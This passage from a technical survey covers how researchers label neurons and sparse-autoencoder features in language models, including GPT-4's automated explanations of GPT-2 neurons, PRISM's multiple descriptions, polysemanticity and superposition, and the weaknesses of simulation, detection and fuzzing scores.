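*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* identifies another cause, which is that annotators read only the sentences that activated each neuron most. Their judgements show how many of those sentences fit a label, but not how often the neuron stays inactive on other text that fits. A simple check for neuron 221 would be to test whether nearly all questions about song meanings activate it more than other questions do, as they should if it responds to such questions in general.

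### The "race" unit

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, suspected that searching a corpus could give the wrong idea of what a unit responds to. They rebuilt Imaginet, the caption network of Kádár and colleagues, and generated five-word inputs to activate its units as strongly as possible.

Images can be changed gradually to raise an activation, but there is nothing halfway between "horse" and "motorcycle". Poerner and colleagues therefore let each of the five positions hold a mixture of words, with probabilities $p_t$, and adjusted the mixture step by step. At each step the network received

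$$\tilde p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p_t + g_t}{\tau}\right)$$

where $g_t$ is random noise. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ during the search pushes each mixture towards a single word. The resulting inputs activated the units significantly more than the best five-word sequences in the corpus did.

The apparent "horse racing" unit is in the output layer of the pathway that predicts the next word, and its activation is the score for "race". The corpus sequence that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45. The generated input, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspelling comes from the captions), reached 13.32. Poerner and colleagues conclude that words about both horse and motorcycle racing activate the unit, while the corpus search showed only horses.

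Sajjad and colleagues go further and call it a general racing unit. Two of the five generated words are about horses, so this input doesn't show how strongly motorcycles alone activate the unit, or whether running or sailing would activate it. The broader label is still plausible, because a unit that predicts "race" should respond to whatever comes before that word.

Corpus search can also make a unit seem to respond to grammar, because real captions contain words like "a" and "and" whether or not the unit responds to them. For one unit in the pathway that predicts image features, the corpus sequence with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.44. A generated list of foods without "a" or "and" reached 64.46.

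### Two sampling problems

Two invented units show how a sample of text can mislead in different ways. Each corpus has 1,000 sentences:

| Sentences about | Activation of unit A | Activation of unit B | Number in corpus 1 | Number in corpus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contracts | 9 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| cats | 6 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| horse races | 0 | 8 | 50 | 10 |
| motorcycle races | 0 | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 | 730 | 750 |

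In corpus 1, 200 of the 220 sentences that activate unit A are about cats, but the 20 that activate it most strongly are all about contracts. In corpus 2, its top sentences are all about cats. The unit's label changes completely between the corpora, much as neuron 221's does.

Unit B looks like a horse-racing unit in corpus 1. Reading every sentence that activates it wouldn't correct this label, because the corpus has no sentences about motorcycle races, which also activate the unit. Correcting it requires different text, whereas unit A's second meaning can be found by reading sentences that activate it less strongly.

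A real neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, resembles unit A. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) found that activations above 5 almost always came from phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", including the misspelling "exmaple". Many other kinds of text also activated the neuron below 5, so "example neuron" is a reasonable label only for its upper range.

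### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit that responds to contracts and cats is polysemantic because the two are unrelated, but a unit that responds to horse races and motorcycle races is not, because both are races. The distinction depends partly on the reader. Someone who sees a unit respond to fishing, marriage and software may call it polysemantic without noticing that all three involve licences.

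Polysemantic units seem to be common in large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, examined the text that activated 50 randomly chosen neurons and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe in individual units. It is the claim that a layer as a whole represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

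A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. Suppose that two units represent "law" as (0.8, 0.6) and "cat" as (0.6, −0.8). The first unit responds to both concepts, so it is polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular:

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times (-0.8) = 0$$

Rotating the axes would therefore give each concept its own axis. If the same two units also had to represent "tennis", no rotation could give all three concepts separate axes. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, a sentence about cats would produce a reading of −0.5 for "law" instead of 0. This interference matters little if sentences are rarely about more than one of the concepts. A layer with hundreds of dimensions also has room for many more directions that barely overlap.

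More text can show that a unit has several meanings, but not whether superposition is the cause. The changing labels in BERT don't prove that its neurons are polysemantic. Some neurons may respond to one broad property that the annotators didn't recognise. Others may have no nameable concept, even though their top sentences happen to be close together in BERT's embedding space.

### The cost of better samples

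Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several corpora. Running the network on more text takes fairly little compute, since one pass records every neuron at once. Reading the results is much more work, because each added corpus produces another set of top sentences for every neuron.

To see how a neuron's apparent concept changes between corpora, researchers need to read the top sentences from each corpus separately. In 62% of the comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so a combined top ten would contain sentences from only one corpus.

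A difference in results between two corpora means little unless it exceeds the difference between two samples of the same corpus. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored written explanations for the features of sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with few active at a time. On three of four measures, the ten best-scoring features in one random draw of examples overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. The explanations themselves stayed similar according to automatic measures, so labels may be more stable than their scores.

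Sampling from the whole activation range would solve the problem with unit A. According to earlier work summarised in *FADE* (2025), random samples of activating text produce more varied descriptions, while top examples produce shorter ones that omit part of the unit's behaviour. But most text doesn't contain the concept, so people would spend most of their time reading irrelevant sentences. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* suggests sampling high activations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. For unit A in corpus 1, a researcher could read 10 of the 20 sentences about contracts and 10 of the 200 about cats. Counting each contract sentence twice and each cat sentence 20 times restores the true proportions.

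Finding a neuron's rarer meanings requires a large sample of text. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) describes a GPT-2 neuron whose main behaviour appears almost 50 times as often as a second one. At that ratio, ten randomly chosen examples would miss the second behaviour about 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it would require about 150 examples.

Foote reduces the reading by grouping the examples automatically. For each example, he multiplies the vector $h$ that enters the neuron's layer by the neuron's input weights $w$, entry by entry:

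$$e = h \odot w$$

Two examples have similar vectors $e$ if the same parts of the input drive the neuron in both. A program clusters these vectors, and a person then reads a few examples from each cluster. Collecting the examples for all of GPT-2 small took a few hours on one graphics card. Foote kept only examples with activations above 75% of each neuron's maximum, so the clusters could still miss meanings that appear at lower activations. For a neuron with a maximum of 10, this would leave out everything below 7.5, including the range where the Pythia neuron responds to other text. Later methods that also separate a neuron's meanings and describe each one include those in *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025).

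Generated inputs can reveal responses that no available corpus contains, but the search starts again for every neuron. Thompson and colleagues look for text $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i})$$

where $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation and the second term penalises text that a language model finds unlikely. A higher $\lambda$ gives more natural text but usually a lower activation. At their settings, one run tries about 76,800 short prompts for a single neuron. In 60 runs on the Pythia neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so one unlucky run might never reach the range where the neuron responds mainly to "for example". The cost is also high for BERT. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes a search of 5,000 steps per neuron, even though each input was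 a single word, and the researchers sampled only 10% of the neurons.

Generating text for maximum activation also repeats the problem with unit A, because it targets the top of the unit's activation range. Writing ordinary sentences that should activate the unit, and similar ones that shouldn't, is often a better way to test a label. For the "race" unit, these could be captions about horses, motorcycles and runners, with and without a race. The sentences meant to lack the concept also need to be checked for it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that many tests treat all ordinary corpus text as lacking the concept, although some of it contains the concept, so a unit that responds correctly to that text appears to be wrong.

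## GPT-4's written explanations of GPT-2 neurons

All the labels described so far came from people reading text or from a list of concepts. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which OpenAI released in May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 also scored each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. Most explanations scored poorly, and later tests found many errors even in the best ones. Newer explainers often read a wider range of text, and some write several descriptions for one unit. Much of the newer work describes features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons.

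### From activations to a sentence and back

The method has four steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-2 XL processes excerpts from its training data while a program records the neuron's activation on every token.
2. GPT-4 receives the excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with a number beside each, and writes a short explanation.
3. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and some new excerpts, and predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token. This step is called simulation.
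4. The program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

Sources differ on how many excerpts GPT-4 saw. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it saw the top five of 60,000, each 64 tokens long. *Automated Interpretability*, seminar notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives the top 20 of 50,000. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the study's data, reports that scores got worse when tokens with lower activations were included.

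The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) includes an example of the output for neuron 131 in the fifth layer. It gives the neuron's explanation as "citations" and shows its activations on a reference to the Testament of Moses.

The simulation score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$, over all tokens $t$ in all the scoring excerpts:

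$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar{\hat a}$ are the averages. Take an invented neuron that is active on days of the week, and two possible explanations:

| | The | cats | slept | on | Monday | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
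| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Predicted from "animals and days" | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.61 |

The prediction of 8 for "Monday" is twice the real value, but this does not lower the score because correlation does not depend on scale. The false positive on "cats" lowers the score to 0.61. If the sentence mentioned no animals, both explanations would score 1.00.

### Top-activating and random excerpts

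Most neurons are rarely active, so a handful of random excerpts may contain almost no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that they used five of each per neuron. Scores on this mixture were higher than on random text alone.

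Random text tests whether an explanation covers the neuron's ordinary behaviour, including any weaker responses to other concepts. A mixture of random and top-activating text gives much more weight to the strongest activations, so an explanation of a neuron with several meanings can score well if it fits the meaning that activates the neuron most.

The mixture also rarely exposes an explanation that is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". Suppose that one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001". The chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

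$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

Unless "2001" also appears in one of the top excerpts, the explanation will almost always get a perfect score, even though half of it is wrong.

Mixing the excerpts also lets a simulator get a positive score just by predicting higher activations throughout the top excerpts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, where GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts 1 for every token in the five top excerpts and 0 everywhere else scored 0.227.

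The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4, which didn't know which excerpts were the top ones, and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data. Chen also splits the score into two parts:

$$r = W + B, \qquad W = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}, \qquad B = \eta\,\hat\eta\,r_b$$

$W$ and $B$ are the parts of the score that come from within and between excerpts, respectively. The correlation within excerpts is $r_w$, and the correlation between the excerpts' averages is $r_b$. $\eta$ and $\hat\eta$ measure how much of the variation in the real and predicted activations comes from differences between excerpts. GPT-4's predictions had an average $r_w$ of 0.143. Applying the formula to the published averages suggests that roughly 0.13 of its 0.160 score came from predicting the right tokens within an excerpt. The explanations therefore helped somewhat to locate activations, but a total score of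 about 0.2 isn't enough to show this by itself.

### How well the explanations scored

The average score over all neurons was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. A score of 0.8 means the predictions account for 64% (0.8²) of the variance in the activations, after adjusting for scale, while a score of 0.15 means they account for about 2%.

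People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but theirs also scored low, so GPT-4's writing is only part of the problem. Some neurons may not have a short explanation, and the simulator can misapply a good one. Atkinson and Feucht note that larger simulators did better but still fell short of human performance. The simulation score depends on the neuron, the explanation and the simulator, so a low score alone is not enough to determine which of them is at fault.

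Scores fell in deeper layers and dropped steeply as the model under study got larger. OpenAI suggests that the later layers of larger models may be harder to explain. More capable explainers raised the average score only slowly. These results were discouraging at the time for anyone hoping to use the method on the largest models.

According to OpenAI, most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to understand many of the interesting ones. The researchers found some of these themselves, and the study's list of contributions mentions neurons for similes, a neuron for breaks in a pattern and a "don't stop" neuron.

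Scores improved when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to an explanation and revised it after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Training the network under study with a different activation function also improved scores.

The largest improvement came from giving up single neurons. Bills and colleagues started from a random direction $d$ in layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain and simulate it. They then adjusted the direction's weights to increase

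$$r(a \cdot d,\; \hat a)$$

while keeping the predictions $\hat a$ fixed, and repeated the process with a new explanation. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of that layer. This comparison favours the directions, since the procedure chose their weights to raise the same score. It does show that GPT-4 can explain and predict activations well when the thing it describes has a simple pattern.

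### Effects on the model's output

To check the simulation score against effects on the output, Bills and colleagues used a more demanding test, ablation scoring. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's next-token probabilities changed. For comparison, they replaced the activations with the neuron's average:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x,\, n = s(x)),\; m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(m(x,\, n = \mu),\; m(x)\big)\big]}$$

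$m(x)$ is the model's predictions on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over positions in the text, and it measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If substituting the average activation changes the predictions by 0.020 and substituting the simulated activations changes them by 0.015, the ablation score is 0.25. Perfect simulation scores 1, and simulation no better than the average scores 0.

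This test is expensive, so most of the study relies on correlation, which Bills and colleagues found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, because GPT-4 could have written explanations that were useful to another copy of itself but not to human readers.

OpenAI acknowledges several limits:

- A neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short sentence, or the neuron may represent a concept that people have no word for.
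- The explanations describe which text activates a neuron, but not what happens next. A neuron that is active on full stops could help to predict a capital letter, or it could count sentences.
- They don't describe the mechanism behind the activations, so a high-scoring explanation may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.
- The procedure needs a lot of computing power.

### Shorter prompts for the explainer

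The original prompt is hard to read because it puts an activation after every token. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler formats in 2023. One leaves the text intact and lists the most active tokens after it. Another puts square brackets around those tokens. The other two combine the list and the brackets, one with activation values and one without.

The table gives the average prompt length in tokens, the simulation scores on randomly chosen neurons, and the average human rating from 1 to 5. The ratings cover only neurons that already had explanations scoring above 0.35.

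| Prompt | Length | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| List | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Brackets | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| List and brackets | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| List, brackets and values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, every new prompt format beat the original, and the plain list did best. With GPT-4, the differences were not significant, so the main benefit was lower cost, since the list needs less than half as many tokens. These scores can't be compared directly with the original study's average of 0.15, because Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Five of the researchers rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

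Individual explanations varied more than the averages suggest. The project page for *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives GPT-4's explanations of the same neurons with each prompt. For a neuron in layer 5, GPT-4 wrote "words ending in 'amy'" with the original prompt and gave similar answers with three others. With the prompt with brackets alone, it wrote "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because the excerpts contained words such as "creamy". For a neuron in layer 42, the explanations ranged from successful performance to conversational idioms and verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions. A single explanation may therefore depend on how the researcher formatted the prompt.

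### Errors in the highest-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons chosen at random from those with scores of at least 0.8. They treated each explanation $E$ as a strict claim about a neuron $a$: for every test string $q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!]$$

where $[\![E]\!]$ is the set of strings that fit the explanation. The neuron should be active on all of these strings and on nothing else.

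This required two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

On average, 64% of the strings that fitted an explanation activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation (recall). The combined score, F1, was 0.56. Pairing neurons with other neurons' explanations reduced F1 to zero, so GPT-4's explanations contain information about the specific neurons they describe.

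Some explanations covered words that did not activate the neuron. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". One explained as four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003", and one explained as colours was not active on "magenta".

Part of the low recall may come from counting every activation above zero. GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the highest activations, so they were likely to miss text that activates a neuron weakly. This zero threshold can't explain the low precision, because the neurons were not even weakly active on 36% of the strings that should have activated them.

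F1 also had almost no correlation with the simulation score (−0.1). This is limited evidence against the simulation score, since every neuron in the sample had a score between 0.8 and 1. A sample that included badly explained neurons might show a much stronger correlation.

Some explanations were hard to test because their meaning was unclear. More than 30% of the explanations in the dataset contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, or only things like cheese and tomato sauce. Huang and colleagues suggest that programming languages or other formal systems may be better suited to explanations.

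#### Swapping activations between sentences

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that the model uses. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024" and "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If a neuron carries the year, then giving it the activation from the sentence about 2000 while the model processes the one about 2023 should change the answer to "2001":

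$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the sentence about 2023, $s$ is the one about 2000, $z$ is the neuron's activation on $s$, and $\tau$ selects the model's answer.

They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover 27% of the explanations. Swapping single neurons had no effect, so they swapped groups of increasing size. They selected the neurons at random, by the score of a matching explanation, or by how strongly their activations correlated with the concept in the test sentences.

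On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing at random. The exception was numbers, where it did better. Choosing by correlation worked far better on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect, though that is still more than 1,000 neurons.

Bills and colleagues never claimed that one neuron alone could change the answer, and their explanations don't describe effects on the output. An explanation that fails the test may therefore still describe the neuron's input correctly. But better neurons for these tasks clearly existed, and the explanations didn't help to find them. Someone who used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit would do little better than by picking at random.

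### Five descriptions for one neuron

A one-sentence description can easily miss part of a polysemantic neuron's behaviour. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives every unit five descriptions. It collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, spread evenly over that range. A second model turns the excerpts into vectors, and a clustering program sorts these into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts, in which the most active tokens are bracketed.

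To score a description, a language model writes new text that fits it. The score, AUC, is the chance that one of these texts activates the unit more than ordinary text does, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The evaluation covered neurons in two models and sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features in two others. It included GPT-4's explanations from 2023 and an "output-centric" method, which also uses a unit's effect on the model's output.

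| Method | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 small SAE features | Gemma SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Output-centric | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

PRISM scores 0.85 on GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 scores 0.64, but this difference exaggerates PRISM's advantage because PRISM's score is the best of five descriptions, while GPT-4 writes only one. In a control experiment that paired neurons with descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as GPT-4's score with the correct neurons. PRISM's average description was also about as good as GPT-4's single one. PRISM's real gain is therefore from 0.65 to 0.85, which suggests that at least one of its five descriptions usually fits the neuron well.

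PRISM's clustering always returns five groups, even for a neuron with only one meaning, so five descriptions don't establish that a neuron has five meanings. PRISM measures how similar the descriptions are to each other and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. For neuron 3815 in layer 47, which OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

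These descriptions may be less varied than they look. PRISM groups excerpts by the meaning of the whole text, so it could split the excerpts for a neuron that responds only to "a" and "an" into one group about quantities and another about personal experiences. Testing the neuron on sentences about these topics that don't contain "a" or "an" would show whether it responds to the topics.

### From neurons to sparse-autoencoder features

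Researchers have mostly dealt with polysemantic neurons by explaining other units instead, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which ideally responds to one concept. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline in which a language model writes an explanation for every feature.

The method of Bills and colleagues also remains in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has an *oai_token-act-pair* page that offers a version of the 2023 prompt adapted for newer models, including GPT-4o. Vague phrases such as "related to" still appear, as in one recent explanation there: "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses".

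Other explainers depart further from the original. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a model put a feature's internal representation into words. A language model checks features against reference explanations and examples, and rejects features that mix unrelated meanings. It is also instructed to be wary of vague explanations such as "things" or "context words". Scores from features that pass such a filter would give too favourable a picture of features in general.

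#### Yes-or-no tests

Many evaluations now replace token-by-token simulation with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model reads an explanation and an excerpt and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens in an excerpt fit the explanation.

The choice of negative examples matters for both tests. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models and tools, warns that random text that doesn't activate the feature is a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. For example, if a feature responds only to bread, the explanation "food" is too broad but would rarely fail on random text, because most random text doesn't mention food.

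*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a procedure that deals with several of these problems. For each feature, the explainer is given up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. The tests use separate articles, with up to 50 examples that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. A further set contains text where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. Two language models write explanations and each tests the other's, which makes the tester less likely to interpret a phrase in the same peculiar way as the explainer.

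#### Scores for neurons and features

Recent simulation scores for SAE features are much higher than the 2023 average for neurons. Van der Ben and colleagues report averages between 0.567 and 0.705 for features of Pythia-160M on four corpora, with Gemini Flash as explainer and simulator. The two studies also differ in almost everything else, including the model being explained, its size and the text, so the gap doesn't measure the advantage of features over neurons.

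Chen provides a closer comparison by scoring features and neurons with the same commercial model, Jev, which chooses between fixed answers instead of generating text. On natural text, Jev's average score was 0.331 for 49 GPT-2 small features, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations. For GPT-4's explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, it was 0.197, and 0.017 with shuffled explanations. An open simulator with 8 billion parameters gave a similar difference, scoring 0.194 for features and 0.125 for neurons. The excerpts and model sizes still differ, but these results suggest that features have a smaller advantage than the averages of 0.6 or 0.7 imply.

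In contrast, PRISM reports higher AUC for neurons than for SAE features and concludes that neurons gave more reliable interpretations. However, the neurons and features came from different models. PRISM also selected text by average activation over 512 tokens, which may put SAE features at a disadvantage because a feature that is strongly active on only one word could have a low average.

#### Shortcuts and unstable scores

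Some of the newer tests can be passed without reading the explanation. Chen studied stored fuzzing results for 500 features on Neuronpedia. In 91.3% of the examples that activate a feature, the strongest activation is on the middle token, because the program cuts the text around that token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979, counting both kinds of example equally, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

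Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. The rule still scored 0.880 with randomly placed marks on the negative examples. There was no sign that the language models used the shortcut, but only 16 examples per model could have revealed it. The models' score of 0.838 is therefore hard to interpret, although it may well come from reading the explanations.

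Van der Ben and colleagues, whose lists of top-scoring features changed from one random draw to the next, also measured how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when part of the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that features keep their relative scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the value was 0.860 when the researchers reworded the explanations, 0.568 when they changed the explainer, and −0.021 when they drew a new random sample of examples from the same corpus (estimates can fall slightly below zero). Scores therefore depended much more on the choice of examples than on the wording of the explanations.

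## Concept labels and written explanations compared

Concept labels and written explanations both summarise the text that activates a unit, but they tend to fail in different ways. A label comes from a limited vocabulary, so it is easy to check but often leaves out the property that its words share. A written explanation can name almost any property, including one that the unit doesn't respond to. No study seems to have applied the same test to phrase labels like those of Na and colleagues and to GPT-4's explanations on the same neurons. The available studies compare parts of the two approaches, often on artificial units or groups of words.

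| | Concept labels | Written explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | words, phrases, grammatical tags, or formulas built from them | any sentence the explainer can write |
| Labelled data | none for phrases taken from the training text; annotated text for probes and most formulas | none for the unit itself, but the explainer must already know the concept |
| Cost | runs of the network under study, plus a person's time to interpret the result | at least one call to a language model per unit, and more for scoring |
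| Repeatability | phrase labels are identical on the same network and text; probe rankings also depend on the penalty | wording and meaning can change with the prompt, the explainer and the excerpts |
| Usual test | selectivity, IoU, probe accuracy, ablation | simulation, yes-or-no questions, newly written text |
| Typical failure | the label omits the shared property | the description is too broad or too vague |

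Concept labels require annotated text, which is easier to obtain now that programs can do the annotating. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Atlas, a system that marked more than 33,000 concepts in a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. Atlas attaches short free-form tags to passages in a sample of documents, merges the tags into a fixed library, and trains an annotator to find the library's concepts in any text. The annotations are for training language models with readable concepts, but researchers could also use them to label neurons. A larger vocabulary would, however, produce more accidental matches. If an unrelated concept passes the matching threshold one time in 1,000, a search through 33,000 concepts will return about 33 false matches for every unit.

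Written explanations have also become much cheaper. EleutherAI estimates that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods (about 13 cents per feature) and between $1,300 and $8,500 with its own pipeline (less than 0.6 cents per feature). Concept labels still scale better, because an explainer has to read separate excerpts for each unit.

The two differ most clearly in repeatability. Na and colleagues' program always returns the same label for the same trained network and training text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) warn in their survey of written explanations, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that such explanations are highly sensitive to the prompt and the choice of explainer. A repeatable label can still be wrong, and a different corpus may lead to a different label.

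### Units 690, 244 and 001

A label that lists words can leave out what those words have in common. In a convolutional translation network studied by Na and colleagues, unit 690 in the last encoder layer has the label "what, who, where". The researchers point out that these words have a similar grammatical role, but the labelling program doesn't name that role, so a person has to supply "question words".

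The name "question words" implies that the unit also responds to "why", "when" and "how", which are not on the list. It might also imply that the unit is inactive on "the man who called", where "who" introduces a relative clause. Neither prediction follows from the list. "Question words" is therefore more useful if it is right, and easier to refute, for example by testing the unit on "why" and on relative clauses.

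Unit 244, in the last layer of a classification network, has phrases such as "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place" in its label. Each phrase occurs in only one of the unit's top ten sentences, but all ten have a similar tone. Na and colleagues describe this tone as positive in one sentence and give negativity as the example in the next, but the phrases are clearly negative. The explanation "negative reviews" would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to "our waiter ignored us for an hour", which the label alone gives no reason to expect. But that explanation may be too broad, since the unit might respond only to strong disappointment.

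Unit 001 in the English-to-French network has no good label, although its top sentences contain many commas. The researchers attribute this to the vocabulary, which they had limited to morphemes, words and phrases. The vocabulary must have included some punctuation, though, because a unit in the first layer of a translation network has the label "(", ")" and "-".

The failure to label unit 001 may be informative. If the comma was among the candidates and the unit responded to commas as such, a text of only commas should have activated it more than any ordinary sentence. No candidate did, so either the program never tried the comma or the unit responds to an arrangement, such as a long list. A concept label consisting of a word or phrase cannot describe an arrangement, but a written explanation such as "sentences that list several items" can. Measuring the unit's activation on lists with and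 without commas would show which is right.

A good explainer could probably write something like "question words", "negative reviews" and "lists" for these units, although nobody appears to have tried. Lee and colleagues tested explainers on puzzles, which are made-up neurons with a known correct explanation. One of these neurons responds when an unusual word replaces a key word in a common idiom. With the original prompt, GPT-4 found this explanation in all three attempts. No list of words could express it, because the replacement words share only that they are unexpected. This result shows that explainers can identify such patterns, but one puzzle is too few to estimate how often they do.

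### Scoring both descriptions on one unit

To compare a label with a sentence, a researcher has to turn both into predictions. The label {law, legal} could predict 10 for each word it contains and 0 for everything else. For a written explanation, a simulator reads the sentence and predicts a number for each word, as in the procedure of Bills and colleagues. The table does this for an invented unit and three descriptions:

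| | law | legal | court | the | tax | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | |
| Label {law, legal} | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| "legal matters" | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0.99 |
| "government" | 6 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 0.34 |

The explanation "legal matters" scores higher than the label mainly because it covers "court". Adding "court" to the label would raise its correlation to 0.96, and a program that keeps three concepts per unit might well include that word. The rest of the gap comes from the simulator's graded predictions, such as 7 for "court" and 2 for "tax". A label could also give graded predictions if the program stored a strength for each word.

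The vague explanation "government" does much worse than the label, although it covers all three legal words. From this explanation, the simulator gives its highest prediction to "tax", a word the unit hardly responds to. An explanation that listed only two words would have done better.

However, the vague explanation, "government", scores much lower than the label only because the text contains "tax". Suppose the text had 95 more words like "the", on which the real activation and all the predictions are zero. These correctly predicted zeros would raise the score for "government" from 0.34 to 0.79, but the score for the label only from 0.83 to 0.89.

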